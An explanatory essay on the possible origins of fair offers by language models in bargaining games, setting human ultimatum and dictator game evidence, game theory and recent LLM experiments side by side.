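# Where Fair Behaviour in Language-Model Negotiators Comes From

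## The bargaining games and what people do in them

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, increasingly make decisions for their users, including how to share money with another party. Economists study such decisions with bargaining games, which are short and have fixed rules and known payoffs. Language models that play these games often propose an equal or even generous split, although a player who cared only about its own payoff would keep almost everything. It is hard to tell why they do this, because several different causes lead to the same offer.

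In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to divide sums of $10 or more with a second player, who could accept the division or refuse it and leave both with nothing. In one run with $10, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, proposed equal shares. Its written rationale was that an equal split would "maximize the total utility for both parties" and give both a reason to accept. Neither reason singles out $5, because any division the other player accepts adds up to $10, and the other player might well have accepted $4. A habit of equal sharing picked up from human writing, or a dislike of unequal outcomes, would produce the same offer. Araujo and Uhlig caution that such rationales are not a reliable guide to how a model arrived at its offer.

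### The games

In the *ultimatum game*, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum, say $10. If the other player, the responder, accepts, each gets the proposed share. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The lowest offer a responder accepts is their acceptance threshold.

In the *dictator game*, one player divides the $10 and the other cannot reject the split, so fear of rejection cannot explain why the first player gives anything.

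In the *trust game*, an investor starts with a sum such as $10 and may send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee then decides how much to return. If the investor sends all $10, the trustee holds $30, and a return of $15 leaves each of them with $15. But a trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing, so the two miss out on a combined gain of $20.

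In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does ($5 instead of $3 against a cooperator, $1 instead of nothing against a defector), yet two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators.

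The *donation game* reduces the same conflict to two numbers. A player can pay a cost *c* to give the other player a larger benefit *b*. With a cost of $1 and a benefit of $3, two players who both donate gain $2 each, and two who refuse gain nothing. If only one donates, the donor loses $1 and the other player gains $3. Refusing saves the cost whatever the other player does, so two players who decide simultaneously are in a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers also use a one-way form, in which the recipient has no chance to repay the donor.

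### What self-interest predicts

Game theorists derive the self-interested prediction for the ultimatum game by backward induction, which means solving the last decision first and working back to the start. If the proposer offers *y* out of a sum *p* and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps *p* − *y*.

The responder decides last, getting *y* by accepting and zero by rejecting. A responder who cares only about money therefore accepts every positive offer. The proposer knows this and has no reason to offer more than the smallest possible amount. With $10 and a smallest unit of one cent, the proposer offers $0.01 and keeps $9.99. (The theory also allows an offer of zero that the responder accepts, since the responder is then indifferent between accepting and rejecting.) The same argument applies to larger sums, so a proposer dividing $10,000 also keeps practically everything.

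This solution is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is the best available at every point in the game, including points that actual play never reaches. The weaker and more familiar Nash equilibrium only requires that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone, and in the ultimatum game it rules out almost nothing. Suppose the responder's strategy is to refuse anything under $5. The proposer's best reply is to offer $5, and the responder then has nothing to gain by changing strategy either. Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that the same reasoning can support every possible division of the sum. Backward induction discards these equilibria because they depend on a threat the responder would not carry out. A purely self-interested responder who was offered $1 would take it.

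The near-zero prediction assumes that both players care only about their own money, that the proposer believes this of the responder, and that neither expects consequences after the game. An offer of $5 shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. Even a selfish proposer may offer half if the responder seems likely to refuse a lower offer.

### What people do

People do not play this way. The first ultimatum experiment dates to 1977, when Werner Güth, a new professor in Cologne, obtained 1,000 German marks for laboratory work. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) published the results in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. The stakes were 4 or 10 marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the 21 proposers offered 37% on average, and seven of them offered exactly half, the most common choice. When the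 subjects played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

Later experiments produced somewhat higher offers. In *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40%, with 16% of offers rejected. They also found that inexperienced subjects offered more, which fits the decline in offers in Güth's second week. Even so, experienced subjects still offer far more than one cent, and Güth and Kocher describe the equal split as an extremely robust result of the standard game.

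Responders often reject low offers, though estimates of how often differ. Güth and Kocher report that acceptance falls towards zero quite quickly for offers below 20% of the sum, whereas Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, report that students reject about half of 20% offers. These rejections are the more serious problem for the self-interested account, which can explain why a proposer would offer half but not why a responder would turn down $2 from a stranger in a game played only once.

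Students give considerably less in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game. Henrich and colleagues summarise the usual result as a mean of 20% to 30%, with zero the most common gift. The drop suggests that proposers in the ultimatum game offer some of the money because the responder can refuse. This doesn't explain the whole offer, since people who give 20% to a powerless stranger get nothing in return.

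The source of the money matters for any later comparison with language models. In the standard game it is a windfall, which appears to make an equal split the natural division. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which participants first bid for the two roles in an auction. Equal splits almost disappeared, though responders still received sizable offers. Proposers offered about a third, in line with the higher price they had paid for their role. Equal sharing also weakened in another experiment, where participants earned the role of proposer by scoring better on a quiz.

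The other feature is the size of the stake, and the evidence on its effect is mixed. Henrich and colleagues conclude that the basic pattern holds even when the stake is worth three months' income, and that proposers offer, if anything, slightly more when stakes are high. The meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues finds instead that proposers offer smaller shares of larger sums. It also finds that responders reject fewer offers as the sum grows, but neither study's results resemble purely selfish play.

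Nearly all of this comes from university students. The first sign that other people might behave differently came in 1996 from the Machiguenga, slash-and-burn farmers in the Peruvian Amazon, who offered much less than students and hardly ever rejected anything. Twelve field researchers then took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The players were anonymous to each other, played once, and divided a sum worth at least a day's local wage. Henrich and colleagues (2005) report the following results for seven of the groups:

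| Society | Mean offer | Commonest offers | Rejections, all offers | Rejections, offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 | none made |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 50% and 30% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
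| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 20% and 50% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 15% and 25% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |

Across all the societies, mean offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum to well over half, and the smallest possible offer was not common in any of them. Responders came closer to what self-interest predicts, and roughly matched it in about half of the societies. The Tsimane accepted all 70 offers they received, many of them low, yet Tsimane proposers gave away more than a third of the sum. For each group with at least one rejection, the researchers used the responders' decisions to estimate which offer would have earned a proposer the most. The mean offer was above that estimate in every one of these groups. The estimate assumes that proposers are indifferent to risk, but a cautious proposer would rationally offer more, so generosity does not explain the whole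 surplus.

In the dictator game, which the researchers ran in three of these societies, players also departed from the student pattern. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, an earlier and shorter account of the project by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reports that the most common gift among the Orma was half the stake. Every Tsimane player gave something, and their mean gift was 32%.

The same account links the differences between groups to economic life. The researchers ranked the societies by how much people depend on market exchange and by how much they gain from working together, for example in the large crews that hunt whales at Lamalera in Indonesia. Together, the two rankings accounted for 68% of the variance in mean offers. Individual characteristics such as age, sex and relative wealth did not predict offers. Because there were so few societies and the researchers constructed the rankings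 themselves, the 68% is best read as no more than a strong association.

They suggest that people who meet an unfamiliar game ask what it resembles in their daily lives and act accordingly. Among the Au and Gnau, who rejected offers above half about as often as low ones, accepting a large gift creates an open-ended debt and puts the recipient in a subordinate position. The Hadza share meat extensively but often reluctantly, under the pressure of gossip and ostracism, and their low offers and frequent rejections in the game resemble this pattern. The Aché share meticulously without fear of punishment, and they made high offers that nobody refused. Behaviour in the ultimatum game therefore varies between societies, and the familiar figure of 40% to 50% describes people in industrialised ones, mostly students.

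### How a language model is made

A language model goes through several stages of training before it negotiates. In *pretraining*, developers have a neural network predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, and adjust the network's weights (its internal numbers) in response to its errors. This produces a program that continues any text plausibly. The training text contains stories about sharing and advice on negotiating, and can include published accounts of the ultimatum game.

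*Instruction tuning* teaches this text predictor to answer requests by training it further on example requests paired with suitable answers. Training on *human feedback* usually follows. People compare alternative answers from the model, and developers fit a second model to predict their preferences, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. This procedure is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

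*Reinforcement learning on task reward* replaces human ratings with a measurable outcome. The model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success, such as a correct answer in mathematics or a program that passes its tests. In principle, the reward can also be the money a model wins in a bargaining game. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with rewards for correct solutions, and the smaller model in the $10 case learned from R1's output. Developers combine these stages in different proportions and rarely publish all the details, so two models that make the same offer may have learned to do so in different ways.

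### How a model plays

In a typical experiment, the researcher writes the rules of the game into a prompt, and the model replies with an offer. One of Araujo and Uhlig's prompts begins, "You have $10 to distribute between yourself and a person." It then explains what happens if the person declines, and asks how much the model proposes and why. A separate instruction requires the reply to contain a rationale, the amount to keep and the amount to give. No money changes hands, whereas Henrich's subjects could lose a day's wage if an offer was rejected.

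Small differences in wording change the game. In another version by Araujo and Uhlig, the user has the $10 and asks the model for advice, so a generous proposal gives away the user's money. The opponent may be a person or another AI model, or there may be no actual opponent. Araujo and Uhlig, for example, collected offers in one set of prompts and, in another, asked models for the lowest share they would accept. In what economists call the strategy method, responders commit in advance to which offers they will accept. Oosterbeek and colleagues found human responders less willing to accept offers under this method, so a model's stated threshold should be compared with human thresholds obtained the same way.

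Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, had two models play each other, one as proposer and one as responder, again with $10 at stake. They also assigned each model a greedy, fair or selfless character, so a fair offer in their experiment may only reflect the prompt. After a rejection the proposer could try again, for up to five rounds. Backward induction still gives the proposer nearly everything, because the last round is an ordinary ultimatum game and the sum does not shrink before then. But a first-round rejection may just be haggling, since it does not forfeit the money as it would in the one-shot game.

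Models also differ from people in what they remember between games. A model's weights normally stay fixed during an experiment, so it carries nothing over from one game to the next unless the researcher puts a record of earlier play into the prompt. Yadav and colleagues gave both players the full conversation, except for the other side's private reasoning. Araujo and Uhlig cleared the context before every run and repeated each combination of model, sum and player types 50 times. The answers varied little within most combinations. Fifty runs of one model are repeated draws from a single system, so they are not comparable to fifty people, who each bring their own history to the game. A very consistent result shows only that this system answers this prompt in much the same way each time.

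## What it means to say where fairness comes from

When a model offers $5 out of $10, the origin of that offer is whatever caused it. The main candidates are a learned norm, reciprocity, concern for reputation, and the incentives of repeated play. They differ in which changes to the situation would lead the model to make a different offer.

### Four candidate origins

A *learned norm* is a disposition to split fairly that a model acquired from human text or human feedback, and that it applies without calculating what it would gain from fairness in the current game. The model responds to the kind of situation it appears to be in, so if the prompt reads like two people sharing a windfall, it offers half, whether or not the responder can refuse. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2015) use "norm" in a stronger sense for people, where someone who holds a norm feels personally compelled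 to follow it and gets upset when others ignore it. The definition used here leaves open whether a language model has such feelings.

With *reciprocity*, the agent responds to how its partner has treated the agent (direct reciprocity) or others (indirect reciprocity). Under direct reciprocity, a proposer who received $5 from this partner yesterday offers $5 today, and one who received $1 offers less. Reciprocity alone cannot explain a fair offer to a stranger, because the proposer knows of no past behaviour to respond to.

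An agent with a *reputation concern* acts fairly to protect its own record, because third parties will learn of the act and respond to it later. An indirect reciprocator responds to its partner's record instead. The two are easy to confuse, and they go together because people who are treated according to their record have a reason to keep a good one.

An agent has a *repeated-game incentive* to be fair when fairness now protects its earnings in later rounds with the same partner. Its behaviour depends on the continuation probability δ, which is the chance that another round follows, and on how much it would lose if the partner turned against it. An agent with only this motive stops sharing in a round it knows to be the last, even if its partner has been generous throughout, whereas a reciprocator still repays the generosity.

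The definition of a learned norm includes where the disposition came from, while the other definitions cover only what the agent responds to. So if a model learned to reciprocate from human text, two of the labels would be partly right.

### Two questions about one offer

"Where does the agent's fairness come from?" can mean either "What does the agent respond to when it decides?" or "What in its training made it respond that way?"

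Biologists have a similar distinction, associated with Ernst Mayr, between proximate and ultimate causes. An ultimate explanation concerns why a behaviour exists, and a proximate one concerns how it works (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011, *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*). In *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), the game theorist Ken Binmore gives the example of birdsong. The proximate cause of singing in early spring is a long chain of chemical reactions inside the bird. The ultimate cause is that singing signals a claim to territory and so prevents unnecessary fights. The bird is unaware of this ultimate cause, and the two explanations are compatible.

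The proximate cause of a language model's offer is the prompt and what the network computes from it. The counterpart of the ultimate cause is whatever training favoured, which depends on the stage. Pretraining favours fair answers if people tend to write them, and human feedback favours them if raters like them. Training favours fair answers for the money they earn only when developers reward the model for its winnings, which is the closest parallel to natural selection.

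The parallel is loose in another way, since training also resembles an upbringing. Konner (2021) adds intermediate causes between the ultimate and the proximate, which include maturation, the everyday effects of the environment, and sensitive periods, when experience has unusually lasting effects. If training is one of these intermediate causes, the ultimate cause of a model's fairness is the history that made people fair.

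Behaviour alone may not answer either question. Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* when they predict the same behaviour in every condition that researchers have tested. An equal split in one anonymous game fits a norm of equal sharing, but it also fits a concern for reputation if the model treats the researcher as an audience. Testing a condition in which nobody could ever learn of the offer might separate the two explanations. The training question is harder because, if two models gave the same answers to every possible prompt, researchers could not tell from any game that one had learned from human text and the other from its own winnings. They would need evidence about the training itself.

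### Norms as the residue of repeated play

Binmore's theory of fairness starts from repeated play. One of his examples is the vampire bat, which is likely to die if it goes about sixty hours without blood. Bats regurgitate blood for hungry roostmates, including unrelated ones. They are much more likely to help a bat that has helped them before, so a bat that refuses to share risks going hungry later.

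The general result behind this is the *folk theorem*. It applies when players are patient, expect to keep meeting, and can observe what the others do. Any outcome can then be an equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as each player averages more than they could secure against a partner determined to punish them. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, that secure amount is $1, because the best reply to constant defection is to defect. Steady cooperation pays $3 each, so the threat of permanent defection can sustain it. The same threat can also sustain an arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other defects every fourth round, because their averages, $2.25 and $3.50, are both above $1.

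Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible without determining who gets what. Binmore argues that fairness evolved to settle this, much as a country settles on driving on the left or the right. In his account, fairness selects among arrangements that self-interest can already sustain, rather than overriding self-interest. He notes that members of foraging societies secretly hoard food when they think they can get away with it.

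Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, also proposes that people select the arrangement in which each person's gain *g* is proportional to a socially recognised worth *w*, so that for two people, A and E, *g*<sub>A</sub>/*w*<sub>A</sub> = *g*<sub>E</sub>/*w*<sub>E</sub>. With $10 to divide and equal worth, each gets $5. If one counts as twice as worthy, the split is $6.67 to $3.33. This rule fits the experiments in which proposers who had bought or earned their role kept more, but it would fit almost any other division too, unless something fixes the weights in advance. Binmore argues that social evolution gradually adjusts them until the fair split matches what rational bargainers would agree on anyway.

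The philosopher Brian Skyrms examines how far the theory depends on an open-ended future. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it, and by backward induction cooperation can unravel in earlier rounds too. Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, The Game of Life*, identifies three viable ways to treat games with a finite horizon, each with different consequences for Binmore's account of morality.

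Most of this reasoning concerns cooperation in general. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, apply it to a reduced ultimatum game in which the proposer offers either half or very little, and the responder demands either half or very little. In a single game, fair play is not evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population of fair players cannot reliably resist players with other strategies. As long as proposers offer half, responders who demand little earn exactly as much as those who insist on half. Undemanding responders can therefore become common, and low offers then earn proposers more. Repetition can prevent this if proposers copy the responder's previous demand, because demanding little then brings a low offer in the next round. Mandal and colleagues show mathematically that fair players can resist unfair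 ones in the repeated game, although which fair strategies succeed depends on how long the game is likely to last.

None of this requires anyone to do the calculation. Binmore holds that people copy the habits of successful neighbours without understanding why those habits work. Such habits can then appear where they serve no purpose. His example is a young jackdaw that the zoologist Konrad Lorenz watched go through the motions of bathing on a marble-topped table. A one-off anonymous game with a stranger may trigger human fairness in the same way.

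If so, fairness should fade as people get used to the game. It does in the prisoner's dilemma, where Binmore reports that nearly all subjects defect after playing for money about ten times. Ultimatum offers fall much less with experience, probably because responders keep rejecting low offers, so proposers never learn that generosity is a mistake.

The *social heuristics hypothesis* of the psychologist David Rand and colleagues holds that behaviour that usually benefits people in daily life becomes an automatic default, or heuristic. People who deliberate can realise that an anonymous one-shot game has no later consequences and that selfishness would earn them more. The hypothesis therefore predicts that rushed or distracted people will be more generous. Some experiments have found this, but Peysakhovich and Rand also cite several that found no effect.

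### The "Habits of Virtue" experiment

Peysakhovich and Rand tested whether a short period of repeated play could create such a habit. They placed 96 people at a Harvard laboratory in one of two environments, assigned at random by session. In both, subjects played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. Each player got 4 units for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone cooperator got nothing. In the cooperative environment, a lone defector got 5 units and δ, the chance of another round, was 7/8, so games lasted eight rounds on average. In the uncooperative environment, a lone defector got 6 units and δ was 1/8, so most games ended after one round.

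These numbers determine whether cooperating can earn a player more than defecting. The harshest way to punish a defector is to defect from then on, which reduces the defector's payoff by 3 units per round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), or 7 in the cooperative environment and 1/7 in the other. A player who defects on a cooperator therefore gains 1 unit and stands to lose 21 in the first environment, but gains 2 and stands to lose about 0.43 in the second. Subjects mostly learned to cooperate in the first and to defect in the second.

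After about fifty rounds, everyone played one-shot games with anonymous partners. These included a public goods game, in which four players can pay into a pool that the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally.

| One-shot decision | After the cooperative environment | After the uncooperative environment |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game: share given | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Public goods game: share contributed | 39.5% | 26.2% |
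| Trust game: share returned | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| Ultimatum game: share offered | 38.3% | 35.0% |
| Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer | 21.5% | 25.6% |

Gifts in the dictator game more than doubled, although the recipient cannot refuse or repay them. Ultimatum offers rose by only 3.3 percentage points, probably because the risk of rejection keeps offers high in both groups. The difference in acceptance thresholds was not statistically significant.

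Subjects also answered three arithmetic puzzles that had tempting wrong answers. The first stage had no significant effect on the 31 who got all three right. Among the other 65, the cooperative environment raised transfers by 16 percentage points on average. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts this pattern, although people who solve such puzzles may differ from others in more than how much they deliberate.

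In an online replication with 237 people, dictators still gave 27.4% after cooperative play and 16.5% after uncooperative play, though they knew the recipients had taken no part in the first stage. This is evidence against the explanation that subjects judged their new partners by the old ones. No group skipped the first stage, however, so the experiments don't show whether one environment raised giving or the other lowered it. Peysakhovich and Rand also acknowledge that earlier work on repeated play and trust found no such carry-over, and that cooperation fades quickly once it is no longer profitable.

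If human norms do arise this way, repeated play rewarded fair dealing, people made it a habit that showed in their writing, and a model learned the norm from that writing. The model's offer then comes directly from a learned norm and indirectly from a repeated-game incentive, even though the model calculates nothing about future rounds.

### The imitation argument

It is tempting to cut the inquiry short by saying that the model was trained on human text, so its fairness is mere imitation. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

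1. Developers trained the model on human text.
2. Human text teaches fair splitting.
3. The model's fair offers come from that text.
4. A disposition copied from text does not respond to the partner or the incentives in the present game.

Language models learn from human text, and many also learn from human ratings or task rewards. Raters may prefer an answer that was rare in the text, and a model that gives that answer has learned to do so from the ratings rather than by imitating the text.

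Human text also contains more than examples of fair splitting. It may include published ultimatum experiments, whose results a model could reproduce, but it also includes advice on driving a hard bargain and the textbook backward-induction solution, which is to offer one cent. Saying that a model imitates text therefore does not explain which parts it imitates.

Even if a model's training data contains fair splits, that does not prove they caused its fair offer. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated players that reach equal splits without any human text. Fair offers can therefore arise in another way, though human text remains the most obvious source for a model trained on it.

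The argument's weakest premise is that copied dispositions ignore the present game. Human text describes conditional rules such as tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then repeating the partner's last move. A model that learned this rule by imitating text and then applied it would still be reciprocating, because its moves would depend on its partner's. The argument confuses how the model learned the rule with how it decides what to do in the game.

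If a model's fairness is "mere" copying, so is much of human fairness, since on Binmore's account people acquire their norms largely by copying. But the people he describes copy others who are doing well, so a habit that stops being useful tends to disappear. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the habits in it are useful to anyone. A model may therefore keep a human norm in settings where the norm has no use.

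### Applying the definitions

A model might cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma and explain that it is playing tit-for-tat. The game has no earlier move to repay and no later round to protect, so neither reciprocity nor a repeated-game incentive fits it as it stands. Tit-for-tat does prescribe cooperation in the first round, so a model that applied the rule out of habit would cooperate here. But the model may instead have misread the prompt and expected more rounds, in which case it is responding to a repeated-game incentive that doesn't exist. Given Araujo and Uhlig's caution about such rationales, the model's stated reason doesn't settle which explanation is right.

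A different case is a learner with no human data that ends up offering half. Zheng and colleagues describe one such study, in which two simulated players learned by trial and error while taking turns as proposer and responder. Each kept a table of scores for its possible choices and updated a score after every round:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (payoff + γ × best score available next)

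Here α sets how quickly new results displace old experience, and γ is the weight on future rewards. Fair splits emerged when α was small and γ was large. Players first dropped the choices that led to failed deals. Responders who valued future rewards then held out for more, giving up some immediate reward, which forced proposers to raise their offers. This cannot be a learned norm as defined here, because no human text or feedback was involved. The fair splits came from a repeated-game incentive during training. If the researchers then froze the scores and had the player meet a stranger once, it might still offer half out of habit. However, the result is less striking than it sounds, because the researchers had already made the equal split one of only three options, alongside a low and a high split.

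A model that is fair only when told that someone is observing it does not apply a fairness norm everywhere. It may be concerned about its reputation, which would mean that it responds to what observers might do later. But it may instead have learned from human text that people behave well when watched, or it may take the remark about observation as a hint that the user wants a fair answer. Either of these would produce the same pattern even if the observer could never affect the model again.

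Finally, a model may be fair because its partner is a copy of itself, which none of the four origins covers. If two copies receive the same prompt in a prisoner's dilemma and always answer alike, they either both cooperate for $3 each or both defect for $1 each, which seems to favour cooperation. Binmore dismisses the related argument that rational players should choose whatever would be best if everyone chose it, because defecting pays more whatever the partner does. He treats the partner's choice as fixed, which is questionable for an exact copy. But real models usually pick their words with some randomness, so even copies can answer differently.

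The argument is weaker still in the ultimatum game, where the copies have different roles. Because its partner is a copy, a proposer could predict the partner's threshold from its own, but if it would accept $3 itself, that is a reason to offer only $3. The proposer might instead care about the copy as people care about relatives. But if it valued the copy's money exactly as much as its own, it would value a split of $9 and $1 as much as $5 each, so this motive would not explain an equal offer either.

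## Fairness as a preference, as caution about rejection, and as a by-product

A proposer who offers half may only want the responder to accept. This explanation requires no norm, reciprocity or concern for reputation, so researchers need to rule it out before they credit a model with any of these.

### When a selfish proposer offers 40

Suppose a proposer has a pie of 100 and a rough idea of how often responders accept each offer. Its expected payoff is the amount it keeps multiplied by the chance of acceptance:

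| Offer | Amount kept | Chance of acceptance | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.2 | 18 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.4 | 32 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.7 | 49 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 50 |

A proposer who cares only about money offers 40. Offering 50 would win over the one responder in ten who refuses 40, which adds 5 to the expected payoff. But it would give 10 more to the nine who accept 40 anyway, which reduces the expected payoff by 9.

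The best offer depends heavily on what the proposer believes. If the proposer believed that only 80% of responders would accept 40, that offer would be worth 48 on average, and the equal split would be best. A risk-averse proposer who values money at its square root, so that each extra unit matters less, also prefers the certain 50 (a score of 7.07, against 6.97 for offering 40).

An equal split in the ultimatum game is therefore compatible with pure self-interest. An offer of 60 out of 100 is much harder to explain as self-interest. Even if everyone accepts it, the proposer keeps only 40, which is more than an equal split would earn on average only if over one in five responders would refuse half.

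### Taking away the risk of rejection

The dictator game removes caution about rejection as a motive, because the recipient cannot refuse. In *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz, Savin and Sefton (1994) ran the dictator and ultimatum games to test whether a taste for fairness alone could explain ultimatum offers. Subjects who played for real money gave less in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game, so a taste for fairness was not the whole explanation.

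The same comparison works for a language model. Caution explains an offer of 45 as a proposer if the model gives nothing as a dictator, but not if it gives 45 in both games. The difference between the two amounts does not measure caution exactly. A proposer who would give 40 anyway already has a 90% chance of acceptance in the example above, so the risk of rejection may add nothing to the offer even if the proposer is aware of it.

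A generous dictator may also be following a learned norm, protecting its reputation or giving the answer it expects the user to like. The comparison separates caution from these other causes but does not show which of them explains the generosity.

### Envy and guilt

Economists often describe a preference for fairness with a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. It expresses *inequality aversion*, a preference that counts unequal payoffs as a loss, whatever caused them. If player *i* receives *x*<sub>i</sub> and player *j* receives *x*<sub>j</sub>, then player *i*'s utility is:

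*U*<sub>i</sub> = *x*<sub>i</sub> − α × max(*x*<sub>j</sub> − *x*<sub>i</sub>, 0) − β × max(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>j</sub>, 0)

The "envy" parameter α sets how much the player minds having less than the other player, and the "guilt" parameter β sets how much it minds having more. A player with α = β = 0 cares only about its own money.

Dictator gifts reveal guilt (β) because each dollar given away costs the dictator $1 but narrows the gap between the players by $2. Giving is worthwhile if 2β is greater than 1, so a dictator gives half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. With $10 and β = 0.6, for example, keeping $8 is worth 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4, less than the 5 from an equal split.

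A responder's acceptance threshold can be used to estimate envy, the weight α that the responder places on getting less than the proposer. Rejecting yields zero, so a responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer *s* from a pie *P* when *s* = α(*P* − 2*s*), which gives α = *s*/(*P* − 2*s*). A threshold of $3 out of $10 implies α = 0.75, and a threshold of $1 out of $100 implies about 0.01. Ultimatum offers are a poor guide to a proposer's guilt because they also depend on the risk of rejection.

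*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) estimated both parameters for models that newer ones have since replaced. Six of its nine models could reliably calculate what each player would receive. These six divided sums of up to $10 in whole dollars, and their average offers ranged from 46% for GPT-4 to 62% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most accepted lower offers than people do and so had lower envy values, though LLaMa 2 13B rejected every offer.

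Ross and colleagues' estimates of guilt are not convincing. They set the guilt parameter β at 1 minus the share offered, which gives GPT-4 a value of 0.54 and the more generous GPT-3.5 Turbo only 0.38. A model that offered nothing would get the highest possible value. The formula suits a different choice, in which a player either keeps the whole pie *P* or has both players receive the same amount *s*. Keeping everything is worth *P* − β*P*, so a player who is indifferent between the two has β = 1 − *s*/*P*. An ultimatum offer is not an equal payment of this kind, so the paper's finding that models have more guilt than people is poorly supported.

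### Dictator games with language models

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten openly available models play dictator games. In their version, the second player can reject the offer, but the first player then keeps the whole pot, so a selfish first player has no reason to offer anything.

The prompts described the game in three ways. The model either advised "Player A", took the role of Player A in a third-person story, or played directly. The table shows typical offers for six of the models, calculated from the paper's regression estimates for prompts that did not ask for reasons.

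| Model | Advising Player A | In the role of Player A | Playing directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Phi 4 and OLMo 2 gave about half under every description, and Gemma 3 kept everything. The Mistral Small models advised Player A to keep nearly the whole pot but gave away about half when they took that role themselves. Llama 4 Scout's giving rose similarly, from 1% to about 45%. The payoffs are the same in all three versions, so a fixed dislike of inequality does not explain these changes.

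It is also unclear whether the models understood that rejection was harmless. Phi 4 justified one offer of 40% by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That is a reason to offer 40% in an ultimatum game, but here the first player does best if the other player rejects. The model may have recognised a famous game and missed the changed rule, in which case its offer still reflects caution about rejection. A dictator game in which the recipient makes no decision would be a cleaner test.

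Cook and colleagues also fitted the Fehr-Schmidt formula, with the labels α and β swapped and random noise added. In their version, a model chooses an offer more often the higher the offer's utility, and a parameter λ sets the amount of noise. Under the usual labels, the guilt parameter was between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the models, but only 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. They could not estimate it for Gemma 3, whose answers never varied. For comparison, they cite human averages of about 0.42 and 0.49 for the two parameters.

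The offers show that guilt is above 0.5 for those eight models, but they do not determine its exact size. With guilt β, envy α and noise λ, the frequencies of offers below half depend only on (2β − 1)/λ, and those above half only on (1 + 2α)/λ. The offers therefore provide only two quantities from which to estimate three parameters. For example, Phi 4's estimates are roughly 1.5 for guilt, 1.8 for envy and 0.3 for noise, but values of 1.0, 0.65 and 0.15 would predict the same offers. A guilt value of 1.5 would also mean that a player would destroy its own money just to reduce its lead over the other player, which no model in this experiment had a chance to do.

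### Hiding the game and steering the model

A model with a stable preference about payoffs should make the same choice however those payoffs are described. Cook and colleagues tested this by disguising the dictator game as currency trading. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and may offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer declines, the trader sells at the full market price. The trader therefore does best by offering no discount, as a selfish dictator does by giving nothing.

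Both Llama 4 models chose zero in this version. Other models also moved towards zero as the descriptions became more anonymous and less like sharing out a sum. Cook and colleagues suggest, from the models' reasoning, that the disguise works partly because it makes the models less likely to draw on what they know of the academic literature. But the disguise also changes the situation, because the trader already owns the position, whereas the dictator divides a windfall. A trader who refuses to give a discount isn't obviously treating anyone unfairly, and people too share less when they have earned their advantage.

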